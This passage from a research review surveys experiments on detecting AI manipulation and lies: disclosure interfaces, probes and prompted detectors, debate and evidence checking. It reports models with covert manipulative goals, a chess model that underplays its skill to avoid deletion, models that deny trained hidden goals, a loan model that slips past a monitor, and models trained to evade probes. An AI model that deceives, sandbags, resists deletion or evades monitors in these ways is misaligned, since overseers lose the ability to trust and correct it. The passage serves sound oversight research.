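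People in the warned groups may have noticed more than they flagged, because someone who has just seen a warning about a message has little reason to report it. That explanation doesn't apply to the groups who read the briefing. They knew what to look for and had a flag button beside every message, but still missed about nine in ten of the messages they should have flagged.

Compliance was about 12 points lower in both briefed groups than in the group without help, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.073 after correction for multiple comparisons). With 30 people per group, the experiment could easily miss a real effect of that size. Nobody has yet shown that a briefing helps, but this result is not good evidence that it fails.

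Some evidence also suggests that noticing manipulation does not protect people from it. Participants flagged the AI's claims to have human memories and feelings more than any other kind of manipulation (14.0%), but followed the accompanying suggestions 73.3% of the time. They flagged flattery in only 4.0% of cases and followed the accompanying suggestions 77.0% of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often bought what it promoted.

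It is less certain whether the warned participants judged better. One of the chatbot's recommendations was a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than the alternative. Participants could check this through a link. Half of the group without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who had the dismissible warning. That is an improvement, but simply distrusting the chatbot would have produced it too, because rejecting this recommendation was the right choice.

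The program also raised false alarms. In the group with the dismissible warning, it caught about 8.7 of the ten manipulative messages but flagged about four of the other 18, so roughly a third of its warnings were false by the researchers' script. The compliance measure covers only the steered recommendations, so it doesn't show how the warnings affected trust in good advice. If they lowered trust by 18 points equally across 100 recommendations, ten of them manipulative, people would reject about two more bad recommendations and 16 more good ones. An overseer who was equally indiscriminate would stop a little more deception but also block a great deal of useful work.

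### Manipulative cues and successful influence

If people notice little manipulation, an organisation might use software to count manipulative cues instead. The count would measure how a system talks, which may not be what makes it influential.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In two conditions, participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. In one of these, the model had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, it had no such instructions and was told not to deceive or invent anything. In a third condition, participants read one-sided information cards instead.

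Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's policy views or their willingness to sign a petition or donate. The instructions to manipulate did help on a few other measures, such as strengthening beliefs about investments. Overall, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success.

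Part of the explanation may be that the outcome measures count every change of mind, including those produced by good arguments. Some cues may also backfire. Conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt tended to have less influence, while those that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings tended to have more. These are correlations, not corrected for the number tested, and the causation may be reversed, since a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting persuasion.

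Tactics and success were also separate in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, where an adviser given a list of psychological tactics was not significantly better at steering decisions than one with only a hidden aim. But the tactics seemed to make the adviser more conspicuous. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned ulterior motives after talking to the adviser with the tactics, compared with 13.2% for the one without. An overseer who looks for tactics would therefore tend to miss the adviser without them, even though it was similarly harmful.

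The results also varied by topic and country. Gemini influenced people most on investments and least on health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. A company that tests a system on one topic and population can't safely assume the same result for others.

### Revealing the hidden aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people can resist manipulation once they know about it. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For 238 of the participants, an interface called DISARM explained what the chatbot was doing.

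After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned these participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply carried a tag that classed it as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be influencing them, and the hidden incentive behind it. A running summary covered the whole conversation.

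The chatbot tried to make participants believe a statement, and they rated how true they thought it was, on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings rose by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller increase and a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.50). The sample was more than three times as large as the one for AI Watchdog.

DISARM displayed the chatbot's plan without having to detect it. Before each reply, the chatbot had to choose a tactic and an incentive, and the interface showed both. The researchers call this an "oracle" design and chose it to test disclosure separately from detection. An overseer facing a system with an unknown aim would lack this information.

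Smith, Rogers and colleagues also had two of their team and a language model label 100 replies from the text alone, without the plan. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, and between 0.01 and 0.11 for the language model compared with them. So even researchers who knew the list of tactics found it hard to agree on which one a reply contained, and the model's labels matched theirs little more than chance would produce.

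The result therefore shows that people can make good use of reliable information about an adviser's aims, but not that they can work out those aims from what the adviser writes. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, judges who knew each speaker's incentives could tell lies from truths far better than judges who only watched.

Overseers sometimes have this kind of information. A company can look up which products its chatbot has orders to promote, or read the instructions a business customer gave the chatbot. It may also have a record of the model's planning, although a model could pursue an aim it never writes down. An aim that emerged by accident in training may not appear in any document.

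DISARM's success is harder to reconcile with the failure of the labels and warning in the bookshop experiment, where people also learned that somebody wanted to influence them. The most likely reason is that the two disclosures gave people different reasons to refuse. DISARM described a concealed motive and explained each attempt to exploit it, while a "Sponsored" label revealed only a commercial interest in a book that might still be worth reading. The experiments also measured different outcomes, with DISARM tested on opinions and the bookshop disclosures on product choice. Smith, Rogers and colleagues tested their tags, explanations and summary together, so they can't tell which of them produced the effect.

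The experiment may overstate DISARM's benefits for several reasons. People who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulating them may feel they should report no change of mind. The chatbot was manipulative in every conversation, so the experiment can't show how much false disclosures would damage trust in an honest adviser. DISARM also changed what people thought of the chatbot more than what they planned to do, lowering ratings of its ethics by 0.85 standard deviations but the intention to act on its advice by only 0.52.

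Participants also rarely challenged the chatbot's motives. They did so in 4.6% of their messages, disputed what it said about six times as often, and carried on with the conversation in 40.5%. Those who went along with it more tended to change their beliefs more (*r* = 0.28), but this may be because people who were already hard to persuade argued more.

### Shoppers, crowd workers and professional overseers

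Most of these participants came from online panels and were focused on something other than oversight; those in the bookshop experiment, for example, wanted a book. Truth-default theory would predict that they rarely thought about deception, so their failure to notice it is weak evidence about what someone looking for it would find. The participants more closely resemble an overseer approving routine outputs.

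The raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had a task much more like an overseer's. They knew that some outputs were wrong, their only job was to find them, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They could also consult the passage or run a program. Their errors are therefore more relevant to professional oversight than the shoppers' behavior, although doubts about how the models were trained limit how far the results apply to ordinary AI systems.

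Time is probably the biggest difference. People with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful readers could evidently do what the raters failed to do in three minutes. An organisation recreates the conditions of the experiment if it gives its reviewers a few minutes per output, but not if it gives them a day and access to the underlying records.

Expertise may matter too, depending on the kind. Professionals have a poor record of detecting lies from signs, so there is little reason to expect a safety team to notice manipulation by its style. Knowledge of the subject is more promising, because an experienced programmer, for example, knows which tests are likely to break a program. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, which they list as a limitation of their study.

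Specialists in AI safety would probably not rely on reading a model's replies in any case. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise from earlier that year in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of the programs that score models in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The teams' methods included searching its training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and examining its internal activity. Experiments on shoppers and crowd workers can't show how well people with that kind of access would do, and the exercise provides little evidence of how well the specialists would have done with only a conversation.

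## Tests of automated lie detectors for AI

Little evidence supports using general-purpose language models in place of human judges to detect lies told by people. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models 700 human statements, including hotel reviews and court testimony. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about the same as people. Giving them passages from the research literature on deception did not help. Changing the theory of deception they worked from mainly changed how often they called statements true, from 32% with the theory about checkable details to 88% with Levine's truth-default theory.

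Programs trained on one kind of statement do better. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, cite an experiment in which such programs classified interview transcripts with 69% to 77% accuracy, compared with 55% for laypeople and 59% for experts. But they note that accuracy ranges from 60% to 90% across programs, and that the programs generalize poorly to other subjects.

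The case for detecting lies by AI is stronger, because researchers can measure what happens inside a model. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the deception team at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argues that a model that lies only when it is unlikely to get caught has to keep track of the truth it is hiding. Its internal activity should therefore contain a trace of that truth even if its words do not. The argument relies on better signs of deception as well as better judges of them. The team concedes that a detector may pick up the wrong trace and then fail on new kinds of deception, and most of the disagreement in this field is about how often that happens.

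### Prompted detectors and probes

A prompted detector is a language model that receives a transcript and a question, such as whether the AI in the conversation lied, and answers with a verdict or a score. It needs no special training or access to the other model's internals, but it can base its answer only on the transcript.

A probe works on internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Researchers run many honest and dishonest statements through the model, record these numbers, and fit a simple classifier to them, usually a logistic regression:

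probability of a lie = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

Here the *a*'s are the recorded numbers, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to separate the labelled lies from the labelled truths. Running a probe takes little extra computation, since the model has already computed the numbers. For some probes, researchers also add the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation, fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer, and take the difference between the probe's two scores. The subtraction removes the effect of any features of the conversation that change both scores equally.

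The best probes and prompted detectors have scored highly in tests. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on models trained to reason step by step, probes were more than 90% accurate at telling a model's arguments for wrong answers from its arguments for right ones. On the smallest models, probes did no better than chance. The researchers had told the models which answers to argue for, and they acknowledge that this may not capture true deception. Among prompted detectors, the large model Qwen3-235B has reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

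*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest probe results. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts and tested them on AI agents doing computer work, some of which had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Detection kept improving as training data was added, up to the full set.

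A one-point lead in AUROC can mean a much larger lead in practice, because AUROC averages over every threshold and an overseer has to choose one that gives few false alarms. At a 1% false alarm rate, one of these probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen agent's harmful steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, did.

The same property of AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for outright falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A wrongly set threshold can also inflate a detector's results. *Did you lie?* traced a well-known result, a hit rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate, to such an error in the code. The corrected hit rate was 73.2%. At that rate,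 if one output in a hundred were deceptive, more than half of the probe's flags would be false.

### The August 2026 study of trained detectors

Many detectors have learned from lies that researchers wrote themselves or copied from other models, which might explain why they fail on new ones. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, tested this explanation by collecting lies that models had produced on their own:

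1. They asked a model a question in a neutral setting and recorded the answer as its belief.
2. They asked again under pressure, such as a role to play, a threat, or a user with a different opinion.
3. If the answers conflicted, they treated the new one as a possible lie, and asked "Are you sure?" to see whether the model would stand by it.
4. They gave the case to GPT-5, along with the relevant facts, to decide whether it was a lie.

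This produced about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess-playing model learned that it would be deleted if its rating rose too high, and then chose a weak move. In another, earlier examples had taught the model that a star marked the correct answer. It then chose a wrong answer marked with a star and defended the choice without mentioning the star.

GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the original labels. Most of the disputed cases involved a model that switched to the user's opinion. The original labels had counted every such switch as a lie, although models also change their answers at random. GPT-5's labels are also uncertain. The team compared them with one human annotator's labels on ten or fewer examples of each type, and GPT-5 and the annotator agreed on between 60% and 100% of them.

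The first test asked models directly about the lies. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99, while the smaller Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80. Models did better when the question was about an AI in a transcript than when it was "Did you lie?". The near-perfect scores call for some caution because a language model had settled the labels, and the detector and the labeller may apply the same criteria for what counts as a lie. Some settings also included an explicit instruction to lie, which makes detection trivial for anyone who can read the instruction.

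Gemma had room to improve, so the team trained it further on half of the lie types and tested it on all of them. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the familiar types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the new ones, barely better than asking Gemma without the extra training. Longer training and more varied examples did not close the gap. The training carried over where the new lies superficially resembled the familiar ones. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to do one task also worked on the chess lies, where the model again pretended to lack a skill. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

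Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. If the computation that picked the starred answer does not feed into the one that writes the justification, the model is hiding nothing, and no amount of training can teach it to report the star.
- Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may drift towards the user's view without any aim to mislead, and a detector trained on such cases learns to recognise agreement.
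- The pressure may have changed what the model believes. A model playing a company's spokesman may hold the spokesman's view for as long as it plays the part, so the detector learns to recognise a change of role.

If models lack access to their own reasons, better data can improve the accuracy of asking them only up to a point. If the labels were wrong, the test may have counted a detector's correct answers as errors. The study's results cannot show which explanation is right. They also provide little evidence about probes, because the study trained only models that answer a question about a transcript.

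### Why detectors are hard to grade

Two of those explanations come from Smith and colleagues, who argued in November 2025 that nobody can yet evaluate a deception detector properly. They care most about strategic deception, in which a model acts as it does because of the effect on someone's beliefs, and not from habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to habit. Habit and strategy may look nothing alike inside a model, so a detector could do very well on a test full of habitual wrong answers and still miss strategic deception.

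One example shows how hard it is to tell planned deception from a learned habit. Researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some people harshly, and the summaries look the same in both cases.

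Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers can ignore intent and look only for statements the model believes to be false, use the model's written reasoning to label examples, train models to have known secrets, or collect cases from real use. They can also train detectors on simple lies and hope they work on complex ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that these approaches are worth trying but insufficient, because most still depend on knowing what the model believes.

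*Did you lie?* combines two of these approaches. The researchers trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours that they deny, and kept only the lies where the written reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. One model, trained to treat the user as a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truths passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

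| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe, applied to the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied to a "did you lie?" follow-up | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Detectors that work when a prompt tells the model to lie thus lose most of their value when the lie comes from training, which is the more worrying case. The team points out that the test is somewhat circular. Verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the method can only supply lies that are already detectable in some way.

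Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues later tested their larger probes on seven of these hidden behaviours and one of their own. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. They scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a secret about gender, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately underperforms at maths. The median was 0.908, well above the 0.75 of the best earlier probes. But a much simpler method matched this, with a median of 0.913. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", regardless of which it would actually say.

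For their own test, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. When the model denied the goal to a business customer, the probe detected the lie almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). When it gave the same denial to a free customer, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that in the free-plan role, the model in a sense does not believe it has the goal. An inspector posing as a free customer would get a false denial, and the probe would be unlikely to flag it.

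### Stress tests and Liars' Bench

A probe can score well by detecting something else that correlates with lying in its training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts in eight earlier probes. They had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared the characters' false answers with the models' normal true ones.

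Most of the probes did well at first, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. The team therefore placed the true answers after the same instruction as the false ones. It also built three tests in which a suspected shortcut pointed the wrong way. One of them set obedience against truth: the model had to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square ones. These are some of the results for the model Llama 3.3 70B:

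| Probe | Characters, separate instructions | Characters, same instruction | Obedience against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-played lies | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The "did you lie?" probe | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cundy and Gleave's probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

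A score far below 0.50 means the probe consistently ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. All eight earlier probes failed at least one test. Seven scored below 0.50 on this one, and the eighth scored 0.00 on another.

The new probe was trained on simple facts and on examples in which the model was instructed to give a wrong answer. Its perfect score on obedience is expected, because its training data separated obedience from truth. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because none of them were in its training data. Other shortcuts probably remain, since on a newer model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three shortcut tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the characters.

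*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) supports the idea that lie detectors often fail because of their training data. Probes trained only on models following instructions scored near zero on deceptive answers, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.00. The model contained the relevant information, but the first set of probes had learned to detect something else.

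These results depend on what counts as a lie. von Klinski and colleagues count the flat-earther's answer as one because it contradicts what the model says in its normal role, whereas Smith and colleagues doubt that playing a part is deception at all. The stricter definition suits research into scheming by AI. The broader one is more useful to an overseer deciding whether to accept an answer, because the role a model is playing doesn't change whether its answer is true.

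Liars' Bench, a collection of tests that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers both lies that models are instructed to tell and lies that they are trained to tell. According to *Did you lie?*, probes and classifiers based on follow-up questions scored close to chance in many Liars' Bench settings. Some of those failures may be due to the test rather than the detectors, because a detector can't find a lie in a model that never learned the belief it was supposed to hide. One Liars' Bench model was supposed to believe that the user was male, but assumed so in only 49% of new situations where it was relevant. The newer models in *Did you lie?* acted on their trained belief in 60% to 78% of such cases.

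### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers another place to look for signs of deception. For the trained lies in *Did you lie?*, GPT-5.5 Pro read each model's reasoning along with its answer and achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far better than the probes. Sometimes the reasoning openly revealed the lie. The model that treated its user as a woman, for example, wrote that it knew her gender and should deny it. But *Did you lie?* had excluded every lie whose reasoning did not reveal the model's belief. The 0.82 therefore measures how well a judge can use revealing reasoning, and it remains unknown how often lying models write such reasoning.

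Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues avoided part of this problem by treating an answer as a model's belief only if the model had given it ten times out of ten. They then gave the model a hint that pointed to another answer, and tested whether probes could detect if its final answer matched the original belief. Leaving the reasoning in the conversation raised every score in the two model families where the team tried it, so the reasoning did add information.

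A model's explanation of its answer can also omit what influenced that answer. In the star test by Hopkins and colleagues, the share of misleading explanations was 51% for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and 78% for one with 27 billion. The models gave these explanations after answering, which may make them less reliable than reasoning a model needs to reach its answer. The FAR.AI team mentions recent work in which models struggled to hide their reasoning on difficult tasks, so written reasoning may be most informative when the task is hard.

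It is uncertain how long models' written reasoning will stay informative. Smith and colleagues consider it a sound source of labels for current models but not necessarily for future ones. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues note that developers have accidentally rewarded or penalised what models wrote in their reasoning, and that models are increasingly able to do without it. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions can teach it to stop writing them down, so developers who want the reasoning to stay informative have a reason not to reward or penalise it in training.

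### Training with a detector in the loop

The same danger arises when developers use a lie detector to decide what a model learns. Cundy and Gleave trained models using a probe that flagged suspicious answers for experts to review. The models tended to be honest when the probe was accurate and training kept them close to the honest starting model. When the probe was weaker and the models could try out many answers, more than 85% of their answers could end up deceptive. For models that learned only from prepared answers, that share stayed below 25% when the probe caught lies at a realistic rate.

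Many of the evasive model's lies scored just low enough to pass but still much higher than honest answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught some of them but also raised more false alarms. When Cundy and Gleave relaxed the pressure to stay close to the starting model, the answers became formulaic, and at the extreme they all opened with the same phrase about responding with caution. A developer could watch for both the unusual scores and the formulaic answers without knowing which answers were lies.

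Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested whether this gets harder as models grow. A larger model gives a probe clearer signals, but it may also be better at finding what the probe misses. The first effect was stronger, and undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion.

A detector set to catch 99% of lies could let so many through because the 99% refers to the prepared lies in the training data. By the end of training, the model was producing its own lies, and training had favoured those the detector missed. The decline with size was statistically reliable for hit rates of 80% or more and less clear below that.

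A 99% hit rate is also hard to get outside the laboratory, because it requires labelled lies from the same kind of work. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detectors that were trained on other collections of lies and set to catch 90% of lies. The false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to between 3.7% and 14% for a Llama model, and from 1.9% to at least 43% for a Qwen model. Experts would spend most of their time reviewing honest answers, which removes the reason for having a detector. All the lies in this data also contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so a language model reading the text could have caught them more easily than a probe.

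### People who overrule the detector

Even an accurate detector may not help much if a person makes the final judgment. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, some of them partly false. Each account came with the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers had invented the detector and set it to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

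With the accurate detector's help, people reached an AUROC of 0.76, while the detector alone scored 0.90. With the poor detector's help, they scored 0.57, not significantly different from that detector's own 0.54. People therefore made some use of the accurate detector's advice, but they would have scored higher by simply following it.

Participants disagreed with the detector mainly by rejecting its accusations. On a 100-point scale, their judgments were about 17 points closer to truth than the accurate detector's "lie" verdicts, but only about three points closer to a lie than its "truth" verdicts. Averaged over both versions of the detector, participants moved further from an accusation when the detector was more confident in it. This could be partly because an extreme score leaves more room for disagreement, but the disagreement did not grow in the same way when the detector was confident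 that a statement was true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability, start by presuming honesty and expect bad consequences from calling someone a liar.

The speakers here were human, and an overseer may feel less awkward about accusing an AI, but the other two reasons would still apply. The result also fits Kleinberg and Verschuere's earlier finding that people's adjustments made a lie-detection program's verdicts worse.

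### When a detector is part of a procedure

A detector's score is still a cue, even though a machine reads it. A prompted detector judges text that the model wrote. A probe uses the model's internal activations, which the model doesn't compose the way it composes an answer, but its training and the role it is playing still shape them. A score therefore doesn't meet the requirement for a procedure, which is to test a claim against something outside the source's control.

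A detector can still help select which reports to check. An organisation could fix a threshold in advance and require someone to compare every flagged report with the system's logs, however convincing the report seems. The comparison tests the report's claims, and the detector makes it more likely that reviewers spend their time on the right reports. The organisation would have to measure the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate on its own kind of work, and keep checking a random sample of unflagged reports. If reviewers could dismiss a flag just from reading the report, the problem that Loconte and colleagues found would return.

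Sometimes there is no log to check, for instance when a developer wants to know whether a model has a goal it denies. A detector's score may then be among the best evidence available. A high score is a good reason to investigate, including by auditing the model's training and internals, but a low score is much weaker evidence. *Did you lie?* concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Probes have improved since then, but the model that hid its goal from free customers would still have passed.

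## Experiments on procedures for checking AI outputs

When an overseer can't tell from a lie detector's score whether a claim is true, they have to check the claim itself. Most experiments on checking claims use honest mistakes or planted errors instead of lies, but a direct check doesn't depend on what the speaker intended.

### Explanations and evidence

An overseer who doubts a claim can ask an AI system to explain it or can look at the evidence. In 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues compared the two by having people check factual claims with either a language model's explanations or retrieved passages. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe the explanations even when those were wrong. In the same period, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues,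 the studies found that explanations reduced over-reliance on an AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a newer comparison with 162 people. An AI system had filled in a table about three articles on threatened animals, with entries such as each study's location and main finding. About 30% of the entries participants saw were plausible but false ones that the researchers had asked a model to write. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and the last saw only a language model's explanation. The researchers told the last group that a different AI would check each entry, but they had prompted the model to justify the entry. It sometimes explained why the entry was wrong instead.

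Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this hides a large difference in the errors they made. With 30% of entries false, the published figures for accuracy and acceptance are enough to estimate how many false entries each group let through:

share of false entries accepted = ½ × [1 + (share of all entries accepted − accuracy) ÷ 0.30]

| What people could see | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | False entries caught (estimate) | True entries rejected (estimate) |
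|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

People with an explanation missed more than half of the false entries. Their overall accuracy stayed high because they accepted nearly everything and most entries were true. They also trusted the AI that filled in the table more than the other groups did, but they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. For entries that summarised or combined several facts, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. Three paragraphs may leave out something that a summary depends on.

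*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help people check facts. Raters judged sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and could search the web themselves. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, raters without the assistant's help were right 69.3% of the time, and raters who saw its search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages were right 73.3%. No other form of help produced a significant improvement.

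The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Also showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to up to 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

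The four-point gain from quotations did not last. When Jain's team returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. The quotations may mainly have saved beginners the work of finding sources. The assistant also chose the quotations, so a deceptive assistant could select them to mislead. A simple text search, like the one Irons and colleagues used to find the paragraphs, is harder to manipulate.

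Where the evidence appears on the screen also affects how much people consult it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people considered the evidence most important, whether or not they also had an explanation. With the evidence beside the answer, they consulted sources much more than people usually do when an answer only links to them.

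Access to evidence is not always enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, hired 106 freelancers to research 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

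People with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, and people without it 74%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%, but would have caught none of the errors. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The results most likely differ from those for the animal articles because the material is harder. Anyone can see that an article says Scotland where a table says Canada, but someone without legal training may read the right statute and still not know how it applies. Seeing the answer before searching may also have led people to look for support for it.

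### Debate before a judge

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues put it forward in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. It usually works as follows:

1. Two copies of a model receive the same question and opposite answers to defend.
2. Each argues for its answer and replies to the other over a fixed number of rounds.
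3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right.

Many experiments imitate a gap in knowledge by using questions about a text that the debaters can read and the judge can't. In the best-known early test, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for judges who had neither the text nor a debate. The debaters could quote from the text, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so part of the gain probably came from showing judges verified excerpts.

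Khan's team also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. When the adviser was more capable, judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and a single adviser on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. Advisers and debaters ran on GPT-4o and could cite reference sources, and each session took about 11 minutes. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single adviser. Debate's advantage was large for judges with mainstream views (15.2 points) and not statistically significant for sceptical ones (4.7 points).

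In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, and about half of these judges changed their minds. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of all their sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of their debates.

This comparison favors debate, because the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. An ordinary AI system is usually right, so trusting it leads to fewer errors. Recchia's team used a more realistic baseline in an earlier experiment with 192 people, who could question a model that was right on three of every four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, reading both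 sides helped participants on questions the model got wrong. Jain's team also tried a one-round debate, which neither helped nor harmed the raters and was significantly less useful than quotations.

The newest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and no hidden text. The debates concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

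The 16-point gain is encouraging, but accuracy started below chance, and judges who became unsure and guessed would also have moved towards 50%. The published percentages imply about 90 judges in this group, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly ten points and is not clearly better than guessing. Judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Among the judges who read debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of the judgements met that threshold.

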